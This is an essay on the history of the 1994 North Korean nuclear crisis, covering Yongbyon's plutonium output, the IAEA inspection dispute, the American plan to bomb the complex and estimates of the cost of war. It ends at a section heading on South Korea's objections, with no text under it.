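# The 1994 North Korean nuclear crisis and why the United States bargained instead of bombing

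## North Korea's plutonium program and the dispute over inspections, 1985 to 1994

The North Korean nuclear crisis of 1994 was a confrontation between the United States and North Korea over plutonium, one of the two materials used to build nuclear weapons. The other, enriched uranium, became the issue later. North Korea made its plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometers north of Pyongyang, and would not let international inspectors establish how much it had made. In the first half of 1994, the American government drew up a plan to bomb the complex but did not carry it out. Instead, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, under which North Korea froze plutonium production at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil, two power reactors of a different type and steps toward normal relations. The freeze collapsed in 2002 after eight years.

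The United States and North Korea were badly mismatched. The Soviet Union, which had been America's only military equal and North Korea's main patron, dissolved in December 1991, ten months after an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), a historical chapter by former officials who worked on the crisis, reports that North Korea's economy shrank by 3 to 5 percent a year from 1989 and by 10 to 15 percent in the early 1990s. By 1992 South Korea's national product was more than ten times the North's, and both Moscow and Beijing were seeking closer ties with Seoul. In the autumn of 1991 South Korea's national security adviser told the American ambassador that some senior North Korean officers claimed to walk to work for their health and to keep the air clean, but really walked because they had no gasoline. Wampler (2017)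 summarizes the declassified cable recording this conversation in *Engaging North Korea*.

### How the reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. When an atom of uranium-235 splits in a reactor, it releases heat and neutrons. Some neutrons split more uranium-235. Uranium-238 atoms absorb others and then decay within days into plutonium-239, the isotope bomb designers want.

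Every uranium-fueled reactor therefore makes some plutonium. A gas-graphite reactor is especially convenient because it needs neither enriched uranium nor heavy water. Graphite slows the neutrons enough to keep natural uranium reacting, and carbon dioxide carries off the heat. Britain and France developed the type in the 1950s to make both bomb plutonium and electricity, and most of the design is public. The analyst David Albright judged in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) that North Korea could build such reactors without significant foreign help.

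An operator who wants plutonium for bombs takes the fuel out of the reactor early. The longer the fuel stays in, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and can set a bomb off too soon. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than six or seven percent unwanted isotopes.

The plutonium in spent fuel rods is mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, workers behind heavy shielding dissolve the rods and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. North Korea did this in a building 180 meters long and six stories high, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Some American analysts at first guessed that the building was a factory for vinalon, a synthetic fiber.

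Spent fuel is normally left to cool before reprocessing, because fuel fresh from a reactor is full of short-lived isotopes that endanger the plant's workers and everyone downwind. Albright puts the ideal delay at two to three months. A government in a hurry can reprocess sooner, as the United States did in 1949, when it processed fuel from its Hanford reactors five days after discharge and did not tell the people living nearby. North Korea's fuel rods cannot stay in a cooling pond for years, because the magnesium alloy around the fuel corrodes in water. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013) concludes that an operator more or less has to reprocess such fuel or seal it in containers. North Korea thus had a respectable technical reason to reprocess, which was what Washington most feared.

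### Counting the bombs

A reactor's plutonium output follows from its heat output, because the fissions that give off the heat also supply the neutrons. For a gas-graphite reactor making weapons-grade material, Albright uses this rule, which is good to about 10 percent:

plutonium (grams) = thermal power (megawatts) × days at full power × 0.9

The Yongbyon reactor is usually called the "5-megawatt reactor" after its electrical output. Its heat output was between 20 and 30 megawatts, and Albright uses 25. It could probably run at full power for at most 80 percent of a year, or 292 days. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, that would produce about 6.6 kilograms a year (25 × 292 × 0.9 ≈ 6,600 grams).

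The calculation for the fuel removed in 1994 is slightly different because nobody outside North Korea had reliable operating records. Albright started from burn-up, the heat drawn from each tonne of fuel, and put it between 400 and 800 megawatt-days per tonne. At the midpoint of 600, the 48 tonnes in the core had delivered 28,800 megawatt-days. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, that gives 26 kilograms; Albright's published estimate is 25, plus or minus 8. The reactor would have had to run at full power for about 40 percent of the time between 1986 and 1994, which is plausible given its early problems.

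Estimating how many bombs North Korea could make from its plutonium also requires an assumption about how much each bomb needs. Analysts at the time commonly allowed about 5 kilograms per weapon, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its inspections around 8 kilograms.

| Burn-up (megawatt-days per tonne) | Full-power days at 25 megawatts | Plutonium in the core | Bombs at 5 kg | Bombs at 8 kg |
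|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 800 | 17 kg | 3 | 2 |
| 600 | about 1,200 | 25 kg | 5 | 3 |
| 800 | about 1,600 | 33 kg | 6 | 4 |

American officials' figure of five or six bombs is in the upper part of this table. Government and IAEA estimates of the plutonium in the core ranged from 20 to 30 kilograms, and 30 kilograms is enough for six bombs at 5 kilograms each. Defense Secretary William Perry publicly said four or five. Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense in 1994, recalled "six or so" in *Testimony of Ashton B. Carter re WMD Developments on the Korean Peninsula*. At least one outside estimate was higher. The Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea* puts the reactor's output at about 40 kilograms in four years, enough for eight bombs. That looks too high, since by Albright's rule a 25-megawatt reactor running continuously for those four years would have made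 33 kilograms.

Officials worried more about the reactors that North Korea had not finished. One, at Yongbyon, would produce about 200 megawatts of heat (50 of electricity) and, by the same rule, could make 40 to 53 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for eight to ten bombs. Another, at Taechon, would produce 600 to 800 megawatts. History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006) estimates that the two together could make 150 kilograms a year, enough for thirty bombs at 5 kilograms each. Sigal's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, a sharply critical account of American policy, also gives a figure of up to 30 bombs a year. That figure may be too high, because Albright thought that North Korea had probably designed the Taechon reactor for electricity, in which case its plutonium would not be weapons-grade. Neither reactor was close to running, but the unfinished one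 at Yongbyon alone would have made more plutonium in a year than the small one had made in eight.

### Joining the treaty, 1985 to 1992

An American satellite photographed the foundations of the small reactor in 1980. The United States pressed the Soviet Union to bring North Korea into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Soviet Union pressed North Korea in turn, offering four power reactors if it joined, and North Korea did so on 12 December 1985. A new member has eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons.

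The IAEA sent North Korea the wrong form for an inspection agreement, and nobody noticed for eighteen months, until North Korea rejected the document as an infringement of its sovereignty. The agency then sent the right one, but another eighteen months passed without a signature. By then Pyongyang had set three conditions, listed in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Berry, 1995): the United States must remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea, it must end Team Spirit, a large annual exercise with the South Korean army, and North Korea must keep the right to cancel the agreement if the nuclear powers threatened it. The reactor had been running since 1986, and by 1989 American intelligence had also spotted the reprocessing plant.

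The George H. W. Bush administration met the first condition, though mainly for reasons related to the Soviet Union. In September 1991 Bush announced the withdrawal of ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide, and before the end of the year South Korea's president declared that there were none in the country. On 31 December the two Koreas signed a declaration renouncing nuclear weapons, reprocessing and uranium enrichment. Washington and Seoul canceled Team Spirit for 1992. In January a senior American diplomat, Arnold Kanter, met a senior North Korean party official in New York, and on 30 January North Korea signed its safeguards agreement, six years after joining the treaty.

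The papers that Wampler collected show that American officials privately expected little from all this. A Pentagon memorandum from the autumn of 1991 recommended a diplomatic approach partly because it would leave the United States on the "moral high ground" in the "very likely event" that North Korea carried on regardless. State Department planners conceded in December that Pyongyang might play for time. They also doubted that China would do anything to endanger the North Korean regime. Pentagon officials wanted to strike any mention of normal relations from the American talking points, and by February 1992 they were asking what "nooses" they could tighten if North Korea stalled.

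Force was not among the options. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, a hawk, had told South Korean and Japanese leaders not to consider "military measures", because talk of them could jeopardize the diplomatic strategy. He was judging the timing as much as force itself. The United States needed allies for its diplomacy, and open discussion of bombing would have scared them off.

American officials also disagreed about whether to reward North Korea for concessions. According to the Brookings chapter, Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew objected at a July 1991 meeting to rewarding North Korea for keeping promises it had already made under the NPT. He argued that if one state were rewarded for that, there would be no end to such rewards. A ban on reprocessing was different. The NPT allows reprocessing under safeguards, so the United States could reasonably offer something in return for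 a ban. Kanter's instructions in New York did not extend to such an offer, and they barred even the word "normalization". Sigal adds that in May and June 1992 North Korean officials twice offered to give up reprocessing in return for light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor less suited to making bomb material, and that the Bush administration never answered. The Agreed Framework was later based on much the same trade.

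### What the samples showed

North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory on 4 May 1992. In it, the government admitted separating about 90 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods, in a single run in the spring of 1990. That is far too little for a bomb. American intelligence had not known of any reprocessing before this admission.

Inspectors then wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes where North Korean technicians had handled purified plutonium, and sent the smears to laboratories in Europe and the United States. The analysts could date the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains a trace of plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 13 years. Reprocessing strips out the americium, so the count begins at zero on the day of separation. If a sample holds *x* grams of americium-241 and *y* grams of plutonium-241, the time since separation is

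t = −(1/0.053) × ln( y / (x + y) ) years

About 5 percent of plutonium-241 turns into americium in the first year after separation, 10 percent within two years and 15 percent within three, so the americium content can be used to date the separation. The North Korean samples were consistent with separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but the country's inventory listed only the one in 1990.

Two other checks supported the same conclusion. Plutonium and the waste left over from extracting it should have the same mix of isotopes, but these did not, so some of the waste must have come from other fuel. The agency also calculated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor than North Korea claimed. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says only that the results suggested undeclared plutonium existed.

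Some of North Korea's explanations were reasonable. Its officials said that waste from a 1975 laboratory experiment had mixed with newer waste. Its technicians had also cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which could in principle wash away one element more than another and distort the dating. But inspectors had also taken samples from nearby areas where nobody used solvents, and those showed the same kind of mismatch. The conclusion that North Korea had reprocessed more than it declared seems about as well established as anything in this history.

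The IAEA could not tell whether North Korea's undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Fuel from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, while fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor could have yielded several kilograms. American intelligence knew that the 5-megawatt reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, which Albright reckoned was long enough to change half the core and perhaps all of it. He put the resulting plutonium at 6 to 13 kilograms after processing losses, while Christensen and colleagues, assuming less use of the reactor before 1989, put the maximum at 8.8 kilograms. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook*, the State Department believed the figure was 6 to 8 kilograms and the CIA 8 to 9. Such estimates led to the phrase "one or two bombs", which journalists and politicians tended to repeat as if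 the bombs were known to exist. Berry records former Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger telling Congress that North Korea already had at least one weapon, while the CIA's new director, James Woolsey, thought it had the plutonium but had not built a bomb.

### Special inspections and the threat to leave the treaty

Examining the waste could settle the question, and in late 1992 the United States began showing the IAEA satellite photographs of places where it might be stored. Early photographs of one site near the reprocessing plant showed round and square holes in a pattern typical of Soviet-designed waste stores. Later ones showed a mound of earth planted with trees and shrubs. At a second site, workers had dug trenches from the plant to a two-story building and banked soil around it until only the upper story was visible. Inspectors had visited that building in September 1992 without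 suspecting that it had a basement.

North Korea refused to let them back, saying that both sites were military. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, which is an inspection of a place the state has not declared. The agency had hardly ever used this power. Blix had reason to be firm, because before the 1991 Gulf War his inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons program, and the agency's reputation had not recovered. On 22 February his staff showed the photographs to the agency's governing board, the first time the agency had used a member state's intelligence so openly. Three days later the board gave North Korea a month to open the sites.

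The Team Spirit military exercise, which Washington and Seoul had revived partly to pressure Pyongyang, began in early March 1993. On 12 March North Korea became the first member of the NPT to give the ninety days' notice required for withdrawal. The IAEA board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April, and on 11 May the UN Security Council urged it to comply by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. American and North Korean diplomats then met in New York, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea "suspended" it. In return it got more talks and a joint statement with assurances against the use of force.

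North Korea now claimed a "unique status", partly inside the treaty and partly outside it. It would let inspectors confirm that it was not currently diverting fuel, but it would not let them investigate the past, because it meant to bargain over that access with the United States. Blix rejected this position, saying that a country could not order safeguards "a la carte". The IAEA told its member states that it could not link the scope of its inspections to a third party's political talks.

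From the autumn of 1993, some Pentagon officials and the chief negotiator, Robert Gallucci, argued for keeping North Korea from getting more plutonium before settling how much it already had. Gallucci told Sigal it was "nuts" to pin down a few kilograms from the past while North Korea went on to accumulate hundreds. The numbers support his argument, since one or two possible bombs mattered less than five or six, and far less than thirty a year. But Blix's position was also reasonable, because if the agency let one state bargain over what inspectors could see, others would soon want the same.

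It was harder to judge whether North Korea was bargaining or only stalling. Sigal rejects the standard view that it cheated and made concessions only when caught. He suggests that it was disclosing just enough to interest the other side in a deal. His best evidence is that North Korea could have unloaded the reactor and reprocessed the fuel at any time from 1992, but did neither for two years. The buried waste sites fit either account, since North Korea would have wanted to hide them whether it was bargaining or cheating.

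A compromise on inspections broke down in March 1994. It had tied inspections to an exchange of envoys between the two Koreas and to the cancellation of that year's Team Spirit exercise, but the parties interpreted the order of these steps differently. North Korea barred inspectors from taking smear samples in the reprocessing plant, and on 15 March the IAEA withdrew its team.

### The unloading of May 1994

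Inspectors could also check North Korea's account against the fuel in the reactor. Nearly all the rods would have eight years of irradiation if they had been in place since 1986, as North Korea claimed, but only five if it had replaced the core in 1989. But a rod at the center of a core burns several times faster than one at the edge, so a lightly irradiated rod might be a late replacement or might only have been near the edge. Inspectors therefore needed to know where each sample came from, and the IAEA asked to set aside about 300 of the roughly 7,700 rods, chosen by position.

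North Korea refused, and on 12 May it told the IAEA that unloading had begun. It let inspectors watch and offered to let them sample the rods later, from the cooling pond. The IAEA replied that the measurements would be meaningless without knowing where each rod had been in the reactor. Everyone assumed there was time to argue, since the CIA expected the unloading to take three months and the IAEA expected six. But North Korea worked around the clock with a new machine unknown to Western intelligence, and it had unloaded most of the fuel by 15 June. Blix had already written to the Security Council on 2 June that the IAEA's ability to trace past diversion was "seriously eroded".

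Christensen and colleagues think that the operators scrambled the rods deliberately. Sigal disputes that the history was beyond recovery. An American technical team flew to Vienna to suggest other methods, including tests on the damaged rods that North Korea had removed years earlier, and Gallucci pointed out publicly that the evidence had been eroded but not destroyed. But all these methods needed North Korea's cooperation, and the evidence that required the least cooperation was gone. The Clinton administration had warned that it would end the talks if that evidence was lost, and on 3 June it broke them off and turned to the Security Council for sanctions.

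Yet the inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and could see that the rods were still in the pond and nobody had begun reprocessing them to extract plutonium for bombs. After two or three months of cooling, the rods could go through North Korea's one working reprocessing line, which Albright estimated could process them all in three and a half to five months. On that schedule, North Korea would finish separating the plutonium around the turn of the year, or in the autumn if the operators skipped the cooling period.

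Bombing Yongbyon in those months would have been a preventive strike, meant to stop a future threat from developing. A pre-emptive strike answers an attack that seems imminent, though many writers on 1994 use "pre-emptive" for both. The case for bombing rested on what North Korea might do with five or six weapons once it had built them, and it had not yet separated the plutonium for them. A government that expects an attack within hours may feel it has no choice, but the Clinton administration had some months to weigh the danger of a nuclear-armed North Korea against the harm from the war that a strike might start.

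## The plan to bomb Yongbyon and the estimated cost of war

In the spring of 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon from the air. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from the people who prepared it, chiefly Perry and Ashton Carter, the assistant secretary of defense (no relation to former President Jimmy Carter). The two men wrote in a newspaper commentary, summarized in Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002), that they had spent much of the first half of 1994 preparing for war in Korea. They described the plan most fully in 2002 and 2003, when North Korea was restarting the reactor and both wanted Washington to treat that as an emergency. They therefore had a reason to present force as a real option, so their confidence in the strike calls for some caution.

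### What the strike would have hit

Ashton Carter gave the most detailed account of the plan in an interview for Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003). The planners went through Yongbyon building by building and worked out where a precision weapon would bring each one down. They looked at the working reactor, the plant that made its fuel, the reprocessing plant and the reactors under construction, which together covered every stage of plutonium production. The unfinished reactors worried officials most, and they were also easy targets because they held no radioactive fuel.

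The strike would have used only conventional weapons. Perry's memoir, reviewed in Hudson Institute's *Haunted by the Bomb*, describes a strike by cruise missiles. In the Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025), Jamie McIntyre, CNN's military correspondent in 1994, recalls an Air Force general telling him of a plan to use both F-117 stealth aircraft and Tomahawk missiles launched from the sea. Both accounts are consistent with Carter's statement that aircraft, cruise missiles or a mixture would have worked. The buildings stood above ground, so the Air Force did not need the heavy penetrating bombs it later developed for buried sites.

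Bombing the reactor risked radioactive fallout because its graphite could burn. In 1986, a graphite fire at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine had helped carry radioactive material across Europe. Carter accepted that a fire at Yongbyon could do the same on a smaller scale. But he wrote in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* that the planners were confident they could collapse the reactor and entomb its plutonium without creating a plume, even if the reactor was running at the time.

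He did not give the calculations behind this. The Yongbyon reactor was much smaller than the one at Chernobyl, producing about 25 megawatts of heat compared with about 3,200. A reactor's stock of short-lived radioactive isotopes, the most dangerous part of any release, depends mainly on its power, so the worst case at Yongbyon was perhaps a hundredth as bad. That makes the planners' confidence easier to believe, but it does not show that falling concrete would smother a graphite fire.

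By mid-June 1994, most of the reactor's fuel was already in the cooling pond, and Alvarez (2020) recalls that it was still there when the first official American delegation reached Yongbyon. Collapsing the empty reactor would have prevented it from making more plutonium, but would not have buried the five or six bombs' worth it had already made. The two men's later accounts tend to blur this further difficulty. Carter told Frontline that North Korea was still preparing to take the fuel out of the reactor that June.

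To keep that plutonium out of weapons, the bombers would have had to bury the pond or destroy the reprocessing plant. The plant was probably the better target, since North Korea had no other known way to extract plutonium from the rods on that scale. In the Washington Post on 15 June, Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's former national security adviser, and Arnold Kanter, the diplomat who had met the North Koreans in New York in 1992, urged the United States to threaten to destroy North Korea's capacity to reprocess unless it accepted continuous monitoring.

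Carter said that the strike would have set the program back "many years" but gave no number. The small reactor had taken about six years to build, so replacing it might have taken as long. But if the spent fuel survived, North Korea would have needed only a new reprocessing line to make its first few bombs. It might have built that line faster than a reactor, particularly if it was willing to work on a small scale and expose its workers to radiation. The strike would therefore have delayed large-scale production for longer than it delayed the first few weapons.

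### What the bombs could not reach

A strike could not have reached the one or two bombs' worth of plutonium that North Korea might have separated in 1989. Carter called this a possible "starter kit" and admitted that nobody outside the country knew where it was. The plutonium for one weapon makes a ball about eight centimeters across, small enough to hide in any of the country's thousands of tunnels and military buildings.

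The same problem would have arisen with the new fuel as soon as North Korea reprocessed it. Carter and Perry warned in The New York Times' *The Crisis Last Time* that plutonium, once extracted, "could be moved anywhere". Unprocessed rods are far harder to move because they are heavy and intensely radioactive, but in 2003 Carter feared that North Korea had trucked even those away. In 1994 the planners knew where the rods were, but a strike would have lost most of its value once North Korea moved or reprocessed them.

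North Korea might also have had undiscovered facilities. Inspectors had missed a basement even at Yongbyon, the most closely watched site in the country. Most of the engineers who had built the complex, largely from published designs, would have survived a strike. They could have started again somewhere less visible, and they would have had a stronger reason to hide their work.

Gallucci, the chief negotiator, was blunter than Carter about these limits. He told Frontline that no one thought military force would stop the nuclear weapons program, and that the aim would have been to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to the negotiating table. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a strike could wreck plutonium production for years and leave the program alive. But Carter expected the destruction itself to buy time, whereas Gallucci saw force as a way to get better terms. On Gallucci's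 view, the United States would have ended up bargaining anyway, after risking a war.

### War plan 5027 and the defense of Seoul

American officials had faced the problem of retaliation before. After North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane in 1969, the Nixon administration drew up more than 25 options for military action in a future crisis, some of them nuclear. *The United States and the North Korea Nuclear Threat* (Wampler, 2019) summarizes the declassified record of a meeting at which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed these options. Kissinger had concluded that the trick was "to preclude a counter blow". He expected that in a similar crisis Nixon would either do nothing or choose an option near the extreme end of the range.

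The plan was for a limited strike on Yongbyon. Ashton Carter was "absolutely confident" that the strike itself would be surgical, but it would have left the North Korean army intact and able to retaliate. A strike large enough to prevent retaliation would already have been a war.

North Korea's army had about a million men, many of them close to the demilitarized zone (DMZ), the strip that has separated the two Koreas since 1953. John Cushman, a retired American general, describes the force as arrayed in attack formations in a paper in the Nautilus Institute's *Military Options in Korea's End Game*. He says the North had two or three times as many weapons as the South, with half the population. Much of the equipment was old, but Seoul is only about 25 miles from the DMZ, and a third of South Korea's population and industry is in and around the city, according to a U.S. Naval Institute commentary.

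The United States and South Korea had a joint plan, Operations Plan 5027, to defend the South against an invasion and then defeat the North. Their staffs had kept it updated for years, and it was separate from the plan to bomb Yongbyon. Carter said the allies expected to destroy North Korea's armed forces and government within a few weeks.

Other senior officers were less sure about the opening days. General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief of staff, said publicly that he could not say whether American forces could stop the North Koreans before they reached Seoul. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said much the same two days later. Carter and McPeak could both have been right, since the allies might have lost part of Seoul and still won the war.

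The American military expected to defeat North Korea even if it had nuclear weapons. General Gary Luck, who commanded American and allied forces in South Korea, advised that one or two bombs might "add to the carnage" without changing the result. Perry, who quoted this advice in *Preventive Defense*, his 1999 book with Carter, also believed the United States would win, but he worried about how many people would die before it did.

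Perry told Frontline that he and his staff had gone over the war plans carefully and concluded that casualties would depend heavily on how well prepared the allies were. He therefore wanted to send more troops before the United Nations imposed sanctions, which North Korea had said it would regard as an act of war.

Reinforcements would have made a war less deadly for the allies, but sending them might also have convinced North Korea that it had to attack before they arrived. North Korea's generals had recently watched the United States spend more than five months building up an army in Saudi Arabia before attacking Iraq. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* (1997), a North Korean officer warned an American counterpart that his side would not allow a similar buildup in Korea. Sending more troops would also have removed much of the strike's surprise.

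### The casualty and cost estimates

Most of the numbers in later accounts of the crisis come from Oberdorfer's book. He reports that on 19 May 1994 Perry, Shalikashvili and Luck gave President Clinton an estimate that the first ninety days of a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers and cost the United States more than $61 billion, little of which it could recover from its allies. North Korean and civilian losses would add to these, but the estimate he reports included no figure for them.

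The United States had about 37,000 troops in South Korea at the time, so the forecast of 52,000 American casualties assumed that large reinforcements would arrive and fight. The estimate was for a full-scale war of the kind described in Plan 5027, not for a single exchange of fire after a raid on Yongbyon.

Oberdorfer also gives General Luck's much larger estimate for an entire full-scale war. Luck thought as many as a million people might die, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans, two to three times the number of Americans who died in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. He put the direct cost to the United States at more than $100 billion and the damage to the region's economies at more than $1 trillion, roughly twice South Korea's annual output.

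Other figures are harder to trace. An article carried by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) cites unnamed "Pentagon experts" who expected 300,000 to 500,000 South Korean and American military casualties in the first ninety days. This is close to the estimate given to Clinton, whose two parts add up to 542,000, but the article dates it to "recent years". The Washington Examiner attributes an estimate of up to one million casualties to Pentagon planners, without saying where or when they produced it. It may be a softened version of Luck's estimate, which was for deaths, because casualties also include the wounded.

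| Estimate | Who it covers | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean casualties | Soldiers, killed or wounded | First 90 days | Oberdorfer, on the briefing of 19 May 1994 |
| Up to 1 million deaths, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans | Soldiers and civilians | Whole war | Oberdorfer, from General Luck |
| 300,000 to 500,000 casualties | South Korean and American soldiers | First 90 days | Carnegie Endowment |
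| Hundreds of thousands of deaths | Civilians | First 90 days | Carnegie Endowment |
| Up to 1 million casualties | Soldiers and civilians on both sides | Not stated | Washington Examiner |
| "Many, many tens of thousands" of deaths | Soldiers and civilians on both sides | Not stated | Ashton Carter, in Frontline |
| "Hundreds of thousands of casualties" | Soldiers and civilians on both sides | Not stated | Ashton Carter, in Harvard Magazine |

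Carter's two figures are consistent with each other. At three or four wounded for each person killed, a common ratio in modern wars, 60,000 deaths would mean some 240,000 to 300,000 casualties. But both figures are hard to reconcile with Luck's million dead. The two men worked on the same war plan, so a gap this large suggests that nobody in the government had a firm estimate. Different assumptions could easily explain the gap, since much depended on whether North Korea used its chemical weapons, how long Seoul's residents had to leave, and how many American troops were in place on the first day.

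Such forecasts could be badly wrong, as the 1991 Gulf War had recently shown. Widely reported predictions before that war ran to thousands of American deaths, but about 150 Americans died in action. Korea was a far worse place to fight, because Seoul was close to the front and there was no open desert where an army could be destroyed from the air. The Gulf War is therefore a reason to doubt the precision of the Korean estimates, but a much weaker reason to think that casualties in Korea would have been low.

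According to an April 1994 cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), South Korea's defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, reminded Perry that the Korean War had caused two million casualties and said that a new war would be "100 times worse". This was a comparison rather than a forecast, since 200 million casualties would be about three times the peninsula's population. Rhee was telling the Americans that South Korea could not bear another war, and Luck's figures gave them little reason to disagree.

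### How much could the artillery have done?

Carter told Frontline that "thousands of artillery tubes" were trained on Seoul. That number is probably too high for the city itself, because most field guns have a range of 15 to 25 kilometers and Seoul is about 40 kilometers from the DMZ. Only North Korea's longest-range guns and rocket launchers could reach it, and these numbered in the hundreds. The rest could hit South Korean troops and the towns between the DMZ and Seoul.

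Roger Cavazos, a former American military intelligence officer, made the best-known case for a lower estimate in *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality* (2012). He calculated that a North Korean barrage aimed mainly at military targets would cause around 3,000 casualties in the first few minutes, and that one aimed mainly at Seoul would cause around 30,000 within a short time. He expected losses to slow after that because some shells would not explode, residents would reach the city's many shelters, and South Korean and American gunners would start destroying the North Korean guns as soon as firing revealed their positions.

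North Korea provided a small real example in November 2010, when it fired about 170 shells and rockets at the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong. Fewer than half hit the island, and four people died. But the island had fewer than 2,000 residents and many shelters, so the attack is better evidence of the quality of North Korean ammunition than of what would happen in a city of ten million.

In *North Korean Conventional Artillery* (2020), Barnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a much grimmer conclusion. They counted nearly 6,000 North Korean artillery pieces within range of South Korean population centers and modeled five kinds of attack. In the worst, a single hour of shelling would kill or wound more than 200,000 people.

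The two studies differ mainly in what they assume North Korea would try to do. Cavazos thought its commanders would save most of their guns for the battle against the allied armies, because shelling civilians would use up ammunition and expose the guns without helping the North win. Barnett and colleagues asked how much harm the guns could do if North Korea used them to terrorize people with little or no warning. Cavazos's account is the more likely one for a war that North Korea was trying to win, but a government that wanted to punish the South for a raid on Yongbyon without invading might behave more like the one in the RAND scenarios.

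Neither study is about 1994, when North Korea had fewer long-range weapons and the allies were less able to find them. Cavazos's low numbers also do not refute the estimate given to Clinton, because he estimated losses in the opening phase of an artillery attack, while the generals estimated how many soldiers would be killed or wounded in three months of fighting. If North Korea had shelled Seoul for a few hours and stopped, the losses might well have been in the thousands or tens of thousands. An invasion could still have caused casualties on the scale that Clinton heard about in May.

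### Why Perry and Carter disagreed

Carter told Frontline that he thought the risk of bombing Yongbyon was "worth running", both in 1994 and in 2003. He would have warned North Korea's leaders that an attack on the South would end their regime, then left them to decide whether to attack. North Korea said it would retaliate, so the United States would have been "calling their bluff". Carter admitted he could not promise the President that the threat was a bluff.

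Carter's case rested on the dangers he saw in a nuclear-armed North Korea. It might sell plutonium to terrorists or other governments, and if the regime collapsed, nobody could say who would end up with its bombs. Its neighbors might decide they needed nuclear weapons too. Carter also thought nuclear weapons would make a second Korean war more likely, because North Korea might believe it could frighten the United States out of defending the South. If he was right, leaving Yongbyon alone also risked war, as a strike did, and the later war could be nuclear from the start.

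Perry agreed with much of this. In the 1999 book he called a North Korean nuclear arsenal the "disastrous" option and blocking it at the risk of war merely the "unpalatable" one. He did not object to force in principle, and in *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy* (Carter and Perry, 2006) he and Carter argued for attacking a North Korean long-range missile. But he told Frontline that in 1994 the administration was willing to risk war but "not willing to initiate a war". According to the April 1994 cable, he had told Rhee that the United States would not start a war but should not invite one by being weak.

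The two men differed most over what North Korea would do after a strike. Perry thought it "quite likely" that bombing Yongbyon would set off a conventional war, possibly including an invasion of the South. By the time of the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), he expected a military response to any such strike "with high confidence". He described North Korea's leaders as evil and reckless but sane, and concerned almost entirely with staying in power.

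That description seems to support Carter, because leaders who want to survive should not start a war that they know will destroy them. Perry answered that the war might begin small and grow. North Korea might shell the South in reply to the strike, the allies would respond, and each side would have reasons to escalate. If North Korea's leaders believed they were about to fall anyway, they might then use whatever nuclear weapons they had.

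North Korea's leaders also could not have reliably told whether an attack on Yongbyon was a limited strike or the start of an attempt to overthrow them. This seems the strongest reason for preferring Perry's judgment. Carter's plan required them to quickly believe an American promise of restraint while American bombs were falling.

Perry says that he set the strike plan "off to the side" without rejecting it, and that the administration decided to try everything else first. Clinton had no strike order awaiting his signature in June 1994, despite headlines implying that he "almost attacked" or "blinked". At the White House meeting on 16 June, Perry presented three military options. Gallucci describes them as ways to prepare for a North Korean reaction to sanctions, and Perry describes them as plans to reinforce the troops in South Korea.

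Scowcroft and Kanter had both left government by then, but their article, published the day before, added to the impression that a strike was close. In a memoir passage quoted in Milan's *Op-ed diplomacy*, Perry writes that some Americans wrongly believed he had encouraged the article. He thought that North Korean officials probably mistook it for government policy, and that it frightened them into inviting Jimmy Carter to Pyongyang. But Carter crossed into North Korea on the day the article appeared, so he must already have been invited.

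## How South Korea, Japan and China limited American choices

South Korea, Japan and China were all far weaker than the United States in 1994, but each could make American plans harder to carry out or less likely to work. The United States could have fired cruise missiles at Yongbyon without anyone's permission, but it would have had to fight any war that followed in South Korea and supply its forces through Japan. China could block United Nations sanctions, which were the main alternative to force.

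### South Korea's objections

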